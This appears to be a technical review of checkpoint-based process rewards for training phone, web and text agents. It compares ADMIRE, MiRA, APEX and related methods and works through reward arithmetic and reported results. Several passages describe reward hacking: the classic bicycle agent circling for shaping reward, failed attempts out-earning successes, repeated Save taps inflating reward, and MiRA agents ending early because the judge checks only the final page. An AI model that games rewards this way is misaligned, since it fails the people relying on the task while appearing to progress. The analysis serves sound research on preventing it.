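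AndroidWorld shows how such queries work on a phone. Rawles and colleagues wrote functions that look for a particular calendar event, text message or file. Some two-part tasks use these functions to give partial credit. In one, the agent must write a note and send its text to a phone number. The program checks for the file and the message separately and averages the two results, so an agent that only writes the note gets half the reward. When the phone's storage doesn't contain the answer, the program can read the elements on the screen, as it does for the task of setting a timer without starting it.

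The contact task needs both methods. Saving the contact leaves a record in the contacts database. The other four checkpoints leave no record there, so their tests have to read from the screen which app is open and what the form contains. Such a test may break when an app's layout changes, but it can compare the name field with the name chosen for that attempt, which restores the information that the placeholder removed. The table shows the likely verdicts in four cases.

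| What happens | Embeddings | Judge that reads text only | State test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent taps Save and the app stores the record | match | match | match |
| The agent taps Save but the app rejects the form | match | match | no match |
| The agent types the wrong name | match | match | no match |
| A direct function call stores the record | probably no match | possibly a match | match |

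State tests also reveal lost progress. If the agent enters the number and then deletes it, ADMIRE's pointer stays where it is, but a test of the form will show that the field is empty. In *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which trains software agents, a program reruns a project's tests each time the agent changes the code and records which tests now pass and which the agent has broken. Cui and colleagues also credit an agent for finding relevant files, but they score what the agent saw, so a command that returns "file not found" gets no credit.

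Cui and colleagues run tests after every change, using a copy of the project so that the agent can continue working. Over 9,600 attempts, each test run took 7.31 seconds on average, plus 1.79 seconds to repeat the agent's change in the copy. With about four test runs per attempt, this added up to roughly 36 seconds, but it lengthened the average attempt by only about two seconds. Writing state tests usually takes more work than running them. Software projects often come with tests, but for a phone task someone has to write a separate check for each checkpoint.

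### The cost of strict order

ADMIRE's pointer prevents an agent from getting credit for checkpoints out of order, but it also means that a missed match blocks credit for all later checkpoints until the missed one is matched. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent reaches all five contact checkpoints in order, that the matcher detects each one independently with probability 0.9, and that it never rechecks a checkpoint it missed. These numbers are assumptions, not measurements of ADMIRE.

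The agent gets credit for the first checkpoint 90% of the time. It gets credit for the second only if the matcher recognises both, which happens 81% of the time. The probability for all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The expected number of credited checkpoints is:

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ ≈ 3.7

A matcher that tested each checkpoint separately would credit 4.5 checkpoints on average. The problem is worse with longer lists. With ten checkpoints, the agent would get full credit only 35% of the time. In real attempts, the matcher sometimes gets a second chance. If it misses the step in which the agent types "Sofia", it may still match "Enter NAME" when the agent types "Lopez". But the agent usually saves only once, so a matcher that misses that step usually has no later one to match.

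The pointer also penalises other routes, even with a perfect matcher. An agent that goes through the dialler never opens the Contacts app, so the pointer stays on the first checkpoint and the agent gets no credit for any of the five. If the matcher could skip forward but not back, it would credit the number and the save. If it ignored order, it would also credit the name, which this agent enters after the number.

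*Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SCPO, a method that has no separate checkpoint list and compares the steps of a failed attempt with those of a successful attempt at the same task. Credit can skip positions in the successful attempt but can't go back, and each position earns credit at most once. A small language model reads each pair of steps together, including the agent's observations and actions. This added 10.4% to training time.

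With a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, SCPO reached 93.7% on ALFWorld. Success fell to 90.1% when Xu and colleagues let positions earn credit repeatedly, and to 90.4% when they processed the failed steps strictly in the order they occurred, which tends to use up credit on routine early navigation. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the 93.7% has a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so these differences are only suggestive. Skipping is also risky because a false match with a late checkpoint forfeits all the earlier ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their matcher can accept steps that are worded similarly but have different effects, and can miss equivalent steps that are worded differently.

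### Calibrating the threshold before training

The best threshold depends on the encoder, the app and the way the writer model phrases checkpoints, so 0.75 won't suit every project. Zheng and colleagues recommend finding it offline, with a small set of labelled pairs from the tasks in question. A careful version of that procedure has five steps:

1. Run the untrained agent on a sample of tasks and pair each step with the checkpoint that the pointer would have offered.
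2. Label each pair by hand from the screenshots or the phone's state, so that the label records whether the agent reached the checkpoint and not whether two sentences agree.
3. Compute the similarities once, then count false matches and missed matches separately at each candidate threshold.
4. Choose a threshold according to the cost of each error, not accuracy alone.
5. Measure the result on pairs from tasks that played no part in the choice.

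Under strict order, the fourth step often leads to a lower threshold than accuracy alone would suggest. In the five-checkpoint illustration, raising the recognition rate from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the chance of full credit from 59% to 77%. A lower threshold also produces more false matches, which give the agent credit it hasn't earned and move the pointer too early.

Labelling takes most of the effort, and tuning the threshold finely has little benefit. With accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about ±5.5 percentage points for 200 pairs and still about ±3.5 for 500. Xu and colleagues found that their agent's success changed little across a range of thresholds, so a rough setting may be enough. The developers should repeat the check whenever the writer model revises the list, because new wording changes the similarities even when the agent's behaviour stays the same.

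## Turning checkpoints into reward without changing the task

Once the matcher has found the checkpoints in an attempt, the training program assigns a reward to each one. If these rewards are too small, the agent learns little more than it would from outcome reward alone. If they are too large, or follow the wrong rule, the agent may learn to collect checkpoints instead of finishing the task.

In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) recalls a well-known case from 1998, in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles around the starting point, because part of every lap led towards the goal and earned the reward again.

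ADMIRE's pointer prevents this kind of loop, but a failed attempt can still receive more reward than a successful one. Suppose the training program gives 0.3 for each checkpoint and 1 for success. An agent that fills in the form but never saves it reaches four checkpoints and receives 1.2. An agent that creates the contact through the dialler reaches none of the checkpoints in order and receives only 1, although it completed the task.

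### Rewarding changes in progress

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids both problems. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can express how far the agent has got. When an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, the training program adds:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With γ = 1, the extra reward is the change in potential, so moving backwards loses as much reward as moving forwards gains. By the theorem, a policy is optimal with this extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without more knowledge of the task, any other change to the reward except rescaling all rewards can make a worse policy optimal.

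The extra rewards in an attempt largely cancel out. If the attempt passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ and γ = 1, they add up to:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials between the two ends cancel, so the discounted sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The agent's actions don't affect the starting potential, but they determine where the attempt ends, so only the final potential can favour one policy over another.

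*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which this changes the best policy. From a state with potential 0, one action ends the attempt with a reward of 100 in a state with potential 10. Another ends it with no reward in a state with potential 1,000. With shaping, the first action yields 100 + 10γ and the second yields 1,000γ, so the second becomes the better choice whenever γ is above about 0.1. Grześ shows that setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends solves this. The potential must also be zero when the agent runs out of steps.

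For the contact task, the potential could be the share of the five checkpoints that the agent has reached. With γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, the totals are as follows.

| Attempt | Reward for checkpoints | Adjustment at the end | Outcome reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates the contact through the Contacts app | +1.0 | −1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fills in the form but doesn't save | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
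| Creates the contact through the dialler | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Scrolls until it runs out of steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total reward equals the outcome reward, so a flawed checkpoint list can't make failure more attractive than success or one successful route more attractive than another. The checkpoints change only the timing of the reward. The agent gets a signal as soon as it reaches one, which helps training methods that estimate the value of each state as they go.

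The same arithmetic limits what this form of reward can do for GRPO. The extra reward makes no difference in versions of GRPO that compare the total rewards of whole attempts. A group of eight failures still has eight totals of zero, so it provides no training signal. To learn from such a group, these versions have to give some failures a higher total than others, and they then lose the guarantee.

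The theorem also has conditions that are easy to break in practice:

- The potential must depend only on the state. A screenshot doesn't show which checkpoints the agent has already reached, so the record of progress has to count as part of the state.
- The discount factor in the formula must be the one that the training method uses.
- The potential must be zero wherever an attempt ends.

Grześ notes that learning with a changing potential is possible under fairly mild conditions, so revising a checkpoint list need not break the guarantee. But the guarantee covers only which policies are best, and a poor potential can still slow training.

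The ideal potential of a state is the reward that the best policy would earn from there. Klassen describes an experiment by Ng and colleagues that approximates this potential from a list much like a checkpoint list. An agent on a grid must pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, which makes five subgoals. After n subgoals, the potential is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where t is an estimate of the steps needed to go straight to the goal. After two subgoals it is −0.5t, meaning about half the work remains. The formula treats the subgoals as equally far apart, as does any score that counts each of five checkpoints as a fifth of the task.

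### How ADMIRE treats successes and failures

ADMIRE doesn't reward changes in progress. Zheng and colleagues use two different rules, and the outcome check decides which one applies to an attempt.

In a successful attempt, only the steps that reach a checkpoint earn a checkpoint reward:

- Step that reaches a checkpoint: R(t) = r(t)
- Any other step: R(t) = 0

In a failed attempt, every step earns a base reward for progress, and steps that reach a checkpoint earn a bonus:

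- Step that reaches a checkpoint: R(t) = k/K + 0.5 × r(t)
- Any other step: R(t) = k/K

Here r(t) is the similarity between the agent's action and the checkpoint, K is the length of the list, and k is the number of checkpoints reached. The full reward for a step is:

R_total(t) = outcome + 0.5 × format + λ × R(t)

The outcome is 1 or 0, and the format term is −1 if the agent's action has invalid syntax and 0 otherwise. The weight λ starts at 0.3 and shrinks by 1% each epoch, reaching about 0.11 after 100 epochs and 0.04 after 200. Zheng and colleagues intended this decay to shift training gradually towards the outcome.

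In this example, an agent attempting the contact task has reached two of the five checkpoints, each with a similarity of 0.8. The table gives the reward for a step at the start of training, assuming valid syntax. The outcome reward is counted at every step, as the paper's notation suggests.

| Step | Failed attempt | Successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0.3 × 2/5 = 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Step that reaches a checkpoint | 0.3 × (2/5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.24 | 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.24 |

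A successful attempt through the Contacts app would normally reach all five checkpoints, but this doesn't affect the right-hand column because the rule for successes doesn't use k.

A step in a failed attempt can earn at most 0.3 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.45, when k equals K and the similarity is 1. Every step in a successful attempt earns at least 1.00, or 0.50 if its syntax is invalid, so every step in a failure earns less than any step in a success. This is weaker than the guarantee of Ng and colleagues, but it rules out earning more by filling in the form without saving than by creating the contact. The ordering holds only if every step of a success receives the outcome reward. If only the last step received it, ordinary steps would earn 0 in a success and 0.12 in this failure.

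The 0.45 limit holds only if k never exceeds K. In the published pseudocode, k can exceed K because an agent can match the last checkpoint repeatedly. Suppose an agent reaches the first four contact checkpoints in four steps, then taps Save on each of its remaining 16 steps because the app keeps rejecting the form. By the end, k is 20, although K is only 5. The final tap earns 0.3 × (20/5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1.32, which is more than the 1.24 for a checkpoint step in a success. If k were capped at 5, the tap would earn 0.42. The code that Zheng and colleagues ran may differ from the pseudocode.

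The paper also defines k in two ways. In the formula, k is the number of checkpoints reached in the whole attempt, so even the steps before the first checkpoint earn the base reward. In the pseudocode, k is the number reached so far, so the base reward grows during the attempt. Under either definition, an agent that reaches two checkpoints and then scrolls aimlessly earns 0.12 for every scroll. With potential-based shaping and γ = 1, those scrolls would earn nothing.

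### What the weight does after normalization

ADMIRE normalizes these rewards over all steps of all eight attempts together, as part of GRPO, before using them to update the policy. It doesn't add up the rewards of later steps, although the theorem about potentials assumes that sum.

Suppose eight ten-step attempts at the contact task all fail. Seven reach no checkpoints, and one fills in the form without saving. Outcome reward would give every step an advantage of zero. Using the total for k and a similarity of 0.8, ADMIRE gives about +3.3 to the four steps that reached checkpoints, +2.1 to the other six steps of that attempt, and −0.4 to every step of the other seven attempts. The group then provides a strong signal, but it also encourages any wasted steps in the best attempt.

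The advantages are this large even though the rewards are small, because the standard deviation is also small. The weight λ multiplies every reward in this group, so it cancels out in the normalization, and an initial weight of 0.3 produces the same advantages as a decayed weight of 0.04.

The weight also cancels out when all eight attempts succeed, which can do harm. Suppose seven ten-step attempts use the Contacts app and reach all five checkpoints, while one uses the dialler and reaches none. The steps that reach checkpoints get an advantage of about +1.1, and all others get −0.9. Training therefore discourages every action in the dialler attempt, even though it succeeded, along with ordinary but required steps in the other attempts, such as declaring the task finished. A single failure in the group would largely remove this penalty, because steps in successful attempts would then be compared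 with steps in a failed one. But as an agent improves, more of its groups consist entirely of successes, and in those groups the checkpoint list alone determines what training encourages, with or without decay.

### ADMIRE's results

Zheng and colleagues trained their agents on AndroidWorld and tested them on AndroidWorld and MobileMiniWob++, a set of 92 small web-style tasks not used in training. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the 3-billion-parameter (3B) and 7-billion-parameter (7B) agents solved.

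| Training | AndroidWorld, 3B | AndroidWorld, 7B | MobileMiniWob++, 3B | MobileMiniWob++, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 32.8 | 52.1 | 57.6 |
| Outcome reward | 26.7 | 39.7 | 55.6 | 51.1 |
| Process reward from GPT-4o | 27.5 | 36.2 | 54.3 | 58.8 |
| ADMIRE | 31.0 | 44.0 | 57.6 | 61.1 |

ADMIRE scores highest in all four columns. On AndroidWorld, each agent completes five more tasks when trained with ADMIRE than when trained on outcome reward. The largest gap is on MobileMiniWob++, where the 7B agent trained on outcome reward became worse than the untrained model, while the ADMIRE agent improved slightly.

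The table shows how many tasks each 7B agent solved at each difficulty, because counts are easier to judge than percentages. The published percentages correspond to 63 easy, 32 medium and 21 hard tasks.

| Training | Easy (of 63) | Medium (of 32) | Hard (of 21) | Sum | Total implied by the main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 33 | 7 | 2 | 42 | 46 |
| Process reward | 30 | 7 | 3 | 40 | 42 |
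| ADMIRE | 38 | 9 | 4 | 51 | 51 |

The paper reports success rates on hard tasks of 19.0% for ADMIRE, 14.3% for the untrained model and 9.5% for outcome reward. It concludes that ADMIRE is uniquely effective on long tasks. But those rates correspond to four, three and two tasks, and a difference of one or two tasks could easily be chance, so the figures don't support that conclusion. Most of ADMIRE's advantage comes from the easy tasks.

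The two sets of results also disagree. The breakdown for outcome reward adds up to 42 tasks, but its main result of 39.7% implies 46. ADMIRE leads by nine tasks if the breakdown is right and by five if the main result is right.

Zheng and colleagues found broader support in two other environments, ALFWorld and WebShop, where they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter text model with GRPO and two related algorithms, RLOO and DAPO. The table gives success rates in percent.

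| Algorithm | ALFWorld, outcome reward | ALFWorld, ADMIRE | WebShop, outcome reward | WebShop, ADMIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.8 | 78.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| RLOO | 76.1 | 84.4 | 57.0 | 63.3 |
| DAPO | 78.9 | 87.5 | 71.9 | 78.1 |

ADMIRE beat outcome reward in all six comparisons, by 2.3 to 8.6 points. It also beat process reward every time, though by only 2.4 points with DAPO on ALFWorld.

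Zheng and colleagues then changed one part of the reward at a time. Removing the base reward from failed attempts reduced performance the most, which suggests that much of ADMIRE's benefit comes from ranking failures by how far they got. Adding the base reward to successful attempts also reduced performance. They explain that success is already a sufficient signal and that the extra reward dilutes the credit for important steps. The base reward may also make a valid alternative route look worse, since an ordinary step in a success through the Contacts app would earn 1.30, while the same step in a success through the dialler would still earn 1.00.

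Removing the decay did not reduce success, which rose slightly on MobileMiniWob++, from 61.1% to 62.0%. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the revised checkpoints stay aligned with the policy throughout training. A simpler explanation is that, after normalization, the weight has no effect in any group where all attempts succeed or all fail, except on steps with invalid syntax. The result is therefore weak evidence about the quality of late checkpoints.

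The starting weight made little difference either. AndroidWorld success peaked at a weight of 0.3, remained high up to 0.75 and fell at 0.9. At 0.9, the limit for a step in a failed attempt is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so it can score higher than an ordinary step in a successful attempt. The decay brings that limit below 1 after about 30 epochs, but the agent may have learned bad habits by then.

### MiRA's learned measure of progress

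MiRA, from *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the form that Ng and colleagues described. It rewards an agent for increases in estimated progress, and a separate model estimates the agent's chance of real success.

MiRA's judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also writes the checkpoints. It writes exactly four per task, working from the instruction and a screenshot of the first web page rather than from demonstrations. The share of checkpoints that the agent completes predicts success fairly well, though some successful attempts skip a checkpoint.

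To train the progress model, Wang and colleagues label every step of a successful attempt with a number from 0 to 1. If the agent completes checkpoint j at step tⱼ and the next one at step tⱼ₊₁, the label for a step t between them is:

p(t) = [j + (t − tⱼ)/(tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ)] / K

The label rises linearly between checkpoints. The last segment runs to the end of the attempt rather than to the last checkpoint, so closing steps such as checking the result also count as progress.

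Applying this to the contact attempt shows a weakness. The agent completes the first four checkpoints at steps 2, 5, 8 and 10, and the attempt ends at step 12.

| Step | Action | Label | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Open the Contacts app | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Scroll down the list | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 4 | Scroll back up | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 5 | Tap the add button | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 8 | Finish entering the name | 0.60 | 0.07 |
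| 9 | Tap the company field by mistake | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 10 | Enter the number | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 11 | Save | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 12 | Declare the task finished | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The mistaken tap counts as much as entering the number or saving the contact. Training the progress model on many attempts reduces this problem, because mistakes rarely recur in the same place. For the model's initial training, Wang and colleagues also removed attempts that repeated an action more than five times and kept only those shorter than 15 steps.

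The progress model, which they call the potential critic, is a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with an added output layer. It learns only from successful attempts, first from a set that earlier agents collected on 1,237 tasks, and then from new ones during training. If P(s) is its estimate for state s, the reward for a step becomes:

r′ = r + α[P(s′) − P(s)]

Here r is the outcome reward, which is 1 only when the agent completes the task, and α is 0.3. The reward for a failed attempt that ends with an estimate of 0.8 is therefore up to 0.24, compared with up to 1.3 for a success.

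A second model, the value critic V, estimates the probability that the agent will eventually succeed. It learns only from final outcomes. During training these labels come from a model judge, so "real success" here means what that judge accepts. The advantage of each step combines a short-term and a long-term comparison with the value critic's estimate:

A = w[r′ + γV(s′) − V(s)] + (1 − w)[G − V(s)]

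Here G is the discounted sum of rewards from that step to the end, and w sets the balance between the two parts. The first part has less random variation but depends on V being accurate, while the second uses what happened in the rest of the attempt.

This separation keeps the checkpoint rewards out of the value critic's estimate, and Wang and colleagues argue that it keeps them from biasing the agent away from the task. But the rewards still influence what the agent does, because r′ and G both include them and the policy learns from A.

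The reward also breaks two of the theorem's conditions. It leaves out the discount factor, although training uses γ = 0.9, and the estimate stays near 1 at the end of a success instead of returning to zero. The paper acknowledges that its method isn't potential-based shaping in the classical sense. Without the discount factor, an agent can gain reward by moving back and forth between states. If it moves from a state with an estimate of 0.4 to one with 0.6 and then back, it receives 0.06 and loses 0.06 a step later, which counts as 0.054 after discounting, so it gains 0.006 per loop. Under the exact formula, it would lose about 0.023 per loop. The gain is tiny compared with the reward of 1 for success, so it probably matters only when the agent seems unable to succeed.

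### MiRA's results

Wang and colleagues tested MiRA on WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of 165 tasks on realistic copies of websites such as GitLab and Reddit. They compared it with WebRL, an earlier method that trains on outcome reward and creates new tasks from the agent's failures. Both methods started from the same Gemma 3 model, which had already learned to imitate demonstrations.

| Model and training | Success rate | Tasks (of 165) |
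|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, demonstrations only | 30.9% | 51 |
| Gemma 3 with WebRL | 35.1% | about 58 |
| Llama 3.1 with WebRL | 38.8% | 64 |
| Gemma 3 with MiRA | 43.0% | 71 |

With the same base model, MiRA solved about 13 more tasks than WebRL. The gains were largest on GitLab and a shop's administration site. On the ordinary shopping site, MiRA solved 28.9% of tasks, while WebRL with the smaller Llama model solved 40.0%.

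Without the potential critic, success levelled off at about 35%, so the checkpoint reward accounts for roughly eight points. Two changes unrelated to checkpoints also had large effects. With a different policy-update rule, the agent reached only about 33%. Without the long-term part of the advantage, success fell to around 25% early in training, then recovered to just over 37%. Checkpoint rewards clearly helped, but the agent also needed a training method that could use them well.

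The kinds of failure changed as well. The Gemma agent got stuck partway through about 33% of tasks after training on demonstrations, compared with about 25% for WebRL and 21% for MiRA. But MiRA's agent more often finished on the wrong page or with a wrong answer, in about 31% of cases. Wang and colleagues found the same tendency in all their trained agents. They attribute it to the large reward for successful endings, which encourages agents to finish while still uncertain, and to a judge that often checks the final page but not the details of the answer.

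MiRA also does little for an agent that can't begin a task. If the agent never reaches the first checkpoint, its estimated progress hardly changes, so it has only the outcome reward to learn from.

The size of the checkpoint reward mattered much more in MiRA than in ADMIRE.

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 28.5% | 25.5% |

With α at 0.5 or 0.8, the agent did worse than with no checkpoint reward. Wang and colleagues conclude that a large α makes the agent prioritize checkpoints over the task. They describe the tasks used for this comparison as held-out validation tasks, but every figure corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 165, the size of the test benchmark, so the two sets may overlap. If they do, using the validation tasks to choose α = 0.3 would slightly inflate the main result.

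An exact potential-based reward wouldn't change which policy is best at any value of α, although a large α could still make training unstable. Multiplying P(s′) by 0.9 and setting it to zero at the end of each attempt would convert MiRA's reward to that form. Wang and colleagues report no run with these changes, so it isn't clear how much of the decline at high α comes from the reward changing which policy is best.

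## Revising checkpoints when a better route appears

The first checkpoint list for a task describes the route that one successful attempt took, but training changes the agent's route. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to use a search bar instead of scrolling. If the list includes "Scroll to the note", ADMIRE's pointer stops there when the agent searches instead, and the agent gets no credit for any later checkpoint. The agent still receives the outcome reward when it succeeds, but when it fails, it loses most of the partial credit the list was meant to provide. ADMIRE therefore has GPT-4o reconsider the list whenever the agent succeeds.

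### Checkpoint hits on one task

Zheng and colleagues tracked this problem on MarkorDeleteNote, an AndroidWorld task in which the agent deletes a note in the Markor app. They counted how often the agent hit each of four checkpoints during training. With a static list, most hits fell on the first two checkpoints, and the counts dropped sharply for the third and fourth. They think this happened because the agent had drifted away from the route in the static list. With a revised list, the agent kept hitting all four checkpoints, even late in training.

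One task can show that this happens, but not how often. AndroidWorld has 115 other tasks, and those with only one sensible route may not have the problem. The paper gives no reason for choosing this task, which may be an unusually clear case.

The pointer probably accounts for part of the drop. If the fourth checkpoint is deleting the note, every successful attempt reaches it, because the task requires the deletion. A low count there would mean that the pointer was often stuck at an earlier checkpoint. A matcher that could skip forward would record some of the missed hits without any revision to the checkpoints.

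Hit counts are also almost bound to favour revision, because they measure how well the checkpoint list matches what the agent does, and each revision draws on the agent's latest successes. The third checkpoint late in training may also differ from the third checkpoint early on.

Zheng and colleagues compared their revised lists with fixed lists from people and from a larger agent's training, but not with GPT-4o's first drafts, so the effect of revision alone is unknown. A better test would start from the same GPT-4o lists and compare success rates with and without revision.

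### The update step

In simplified notation, Zheng and colleagues write the update as:

Mᵢ₊₁ = Φ(τ_new, Mᵢ, G, P_update)

Here Mᵢ is the current list, τ_new is a new successful trajectory, G is the instruction, P_update is the revision prompt, and Φ is again GPT-4o. For each task in a training round, the published algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent makes eight attempts, and the outcome check identifies the successes. If there are none, the list stays as it is.
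2. The training program selects one "superior" success.
3. GPT-4o reads the task, the current list, the actions in the selected attempt and the matching screenshots, then returns a list.
4. The training program scores all eight attempts with the returned list.

The prompt directs GPT-4o to treat the current list as good enough and return it unchanged unless the new attempt clearly reveals "more minimal, precise, or effective" steps. Any new version must consist of short steps that begin with a verb, again with placeholders. This default matters because most successes reveal nothing new, and even a rewording that preserves the meaning can interfere with matching.

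The three criteria can conflict. Going through the dialler may be more minimal than going through the Contacts app because it saves a step. "Type NUMBER in the phone field" is more precise than "Enter NUMBER", but it no longer fits the dialler route. The prompt doesn't define "effective" or include a check for whether attempts that followed the old route would still get credit.

GPT-4o couldn't check that directly, because it receives the old list but not the attempts behind it. It also can't offer alternative steps, because its output is a single sequence. It could use broader wording that covers both routes, such as "Open the new-contact form", but ADMIRE's matcher compares wording, so "Tap the add button" might not be similar enough to count.

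Failed attempts never trigger an update in ADMIRE, but one strategy in *Memp* (2025), a study of stored procedures for agents, corrects a procedure when following it leads to failure.

### What ADMIRE leaves open

The largest gap, as with the first list, is that Zheng and colleagues give no rule for choosing the "superior" trajectory. Choosing the attempt with the fewest steps would favour shortcuts. Choosing the attempt that scores highest on the current list would favour the old route, so GPT-4o would rarely receive a better one. A random choice would leave the whole decision to GPT-4o. The selection also covers only the current round, so if that round's only success is clumsy, GPT-4o receives it even if earlier attempts were better.

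The algorithm immediately overwrites the old list with the new one, without testing the revision or providing a way to undo it. A bad revision lasts until another success gives GPT-4o a chance to correct it, which takes longest on the hardest tasks. If only one group of attempts in five contains a success, the algorithm will typically use a bad list to score about four groups with no successes before GPT-4o can revise it. In those groups, the checkpoints provide nearly all of the training signal.

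The paper also doesn't report how often GPT-4o changed a list rather than returning it unchanged, so it is hard to tell whether the conservative default worked.

### ECHO keeps the shorter workflow

When ECHO has two workflows for the same goal, it keeps the shorter one. This rule is fully specified, and Hu and colleagues base it on minimum description length, the principle of preferring the shortest adequate description.

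The rule needs no judge, but it never lets a longer workflow replace a shorter one already in memory, even when only the longer one is correct. The published pseudocode also appears to measure the length of the text instead of the number of steps, so a workflow can replace another just because it is worded more briefly.

Hu and colleagues tested the preference for shorter workflows separately by adding it to Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), a method that stores workflows only from successful attempts. AWM improved slightly but didn't match ECHO. Most of ECHO's advantage therefore probably comes from rewriting failed attempts, and there is little evidence that the preference helps much by itself.

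The rule would be riskier for checkpoints. An agent that follows a workflow without "Save" will fail, which exposes the mistake, but omitting "Save" from a checkpoint list causes no such failure.

### APEX adds to a map

A system can keep an old route after finding a better one. *APEX* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stores checkpoints in a map that lists each checkpoint's prerequisites and the actions that achieve it. The agent can attempt a checkpoint only after reaching all its prerequisites. APEX uses the map to choose which checkpoint an existing language model should try next, favouring those that have earned high scores or that the model has rarely tried. It doesn't train the agent or use the map to compute a training reward.

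By default, APEX updates the map after every five attempts. A language model reads summaries of those attempts and can correct actions, fix prerequisites and add checkpoints for events that occurred in them. It may delete only duplicates. If a revision would change a checkpoint's core goal, the model must create a new checkpoint instead, so that old routes stay in the map. In another step, called fork discovery, the model proposes up to six checkpoints for opportunities that the agent saw but never pursued.

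Li and colleagues designed APEX to prevent agents from settling into a routine. In a small maze, an agent that learned from written reflections kept returning to a reward of 40 and never found one of 80. An agent with no memory occasionally found the larger reward. A checkpoint list with a single route could similarly keep an agent from finding a better one, because it gives credit only for a route the agent already knows.

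APEX had the highest average score over the last five of 50 attempts in each of nine text adventure games. On WebArena, a set of 812 web tasks, it succeeded on 55.9%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative. The table shows game scores when Li and colleagues changed one part of the system.

| Version | Zork1 | Pentari | Ztuu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full APEX | 73.0 | 46.0 | 29.0 |
| Checkpoints without prerequisites | 52.1 | 27.0 | 12.0 |
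| No fork discovery | 65.0 | 24.0 | 5.0 |
| Update after every attempt | 34.6 | 16.0 | 25.0 |
| Update after every 2 attempts | 73.0 | 26.0 | 24.0 |
| Update after every 10 attempts | 52.8 | 30.0 | 22.0 |

Small differences in score between update intervals mean little, because on Zork1 the full system's score had a standard deviation of 13.7 across the last five attempts, and the default interval of five scored 70.2. But updating after every attempt did much worse on two of the three games. Li and colleagues suggest that a single attempt contains too little new experience for a stable update. ADMIRE also bases each revision on one attempt, so it may have the same problem, although its prompt discourages changes.

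All of these versions keep old routes when a better one appears. The results show that a growing map can work, but not that it works better than replacing a list.

The map can't directly express that the new-contact form opens through either the Contacts app or the dialler, because every prerequisite must be met. APEX's prompt offers a way around this by allowing a prerequisite only if the checkpoint is impossible without it. "Enter the name" could then require "The form is open", which would require neither app.

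### Majority votes and fresh checkpoints

A map of checkpoints can still leave out an unusual route if it is built by majority vote. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write up to six plans for a task and keeps the checkpoints that appear in a majority of them. Compared with maps made by experts, the resulting maps scored 82.9% on a measure that combines the share of tool operations found with the share of those found that were correct. But the vote selects typical checkpoints, which may not be necessary. If four of the six plans open the Contacts app and two use the dialler, opening Contacts becomes a checkpoint and using the dialler does not.

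*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids outdated checkpoint lists by not storing any. For each group of eight attempts, a program merges identical states into a graph and looks for states that successful attempts visited. It gives a state more weight if the attempts that passed through it succeeded more often than the group as a whole. The first success through the dialler can therefore add new checkpoints immediately.

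On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, MileGPO had a success rate of 94.6%, compared with 91.5% for GraphGPO, a similar method without checkpoints. When Qian and colleagues gave all discovered checkpoints equal weight, the rate fell to 89.7%, below GraphGPO, which suggests that poorly chosen checkpoints can be worse than none. MileGPO also finds no checkpoints in a group of attempts that all fail, which is where a stored list would help most.

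### Testing a revision before accepting it

A change that raises an average score can still break tasks that worked before. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, studied edits to written instructions that agents follow. The usual rule is to accept an edit if it raises the average score on a set of validation tasks. Under that rule, accepted edits broke 2.5% to 42.8% of the tasks the agent could already solve, depending on the benchmark and model.

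SAGE runs the versions from before and after an edit on the same tasks. It counts the tasks that only the new version solves (wins) and those that only the old version solves (losses). It accepts the edit if the wins outweigh the losses, the difference is unlikely to be chance, and the share of broken tasks stays below a limit. If wins and losses count equally, the test for chance treats each one as a coin flip. With eight such tasks, chance alone would produce eight wins 0.4% of the time and five or more wins 36% of the time. SAGE reduced the rate of broken tasks in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and its final score was the highest in all 20.

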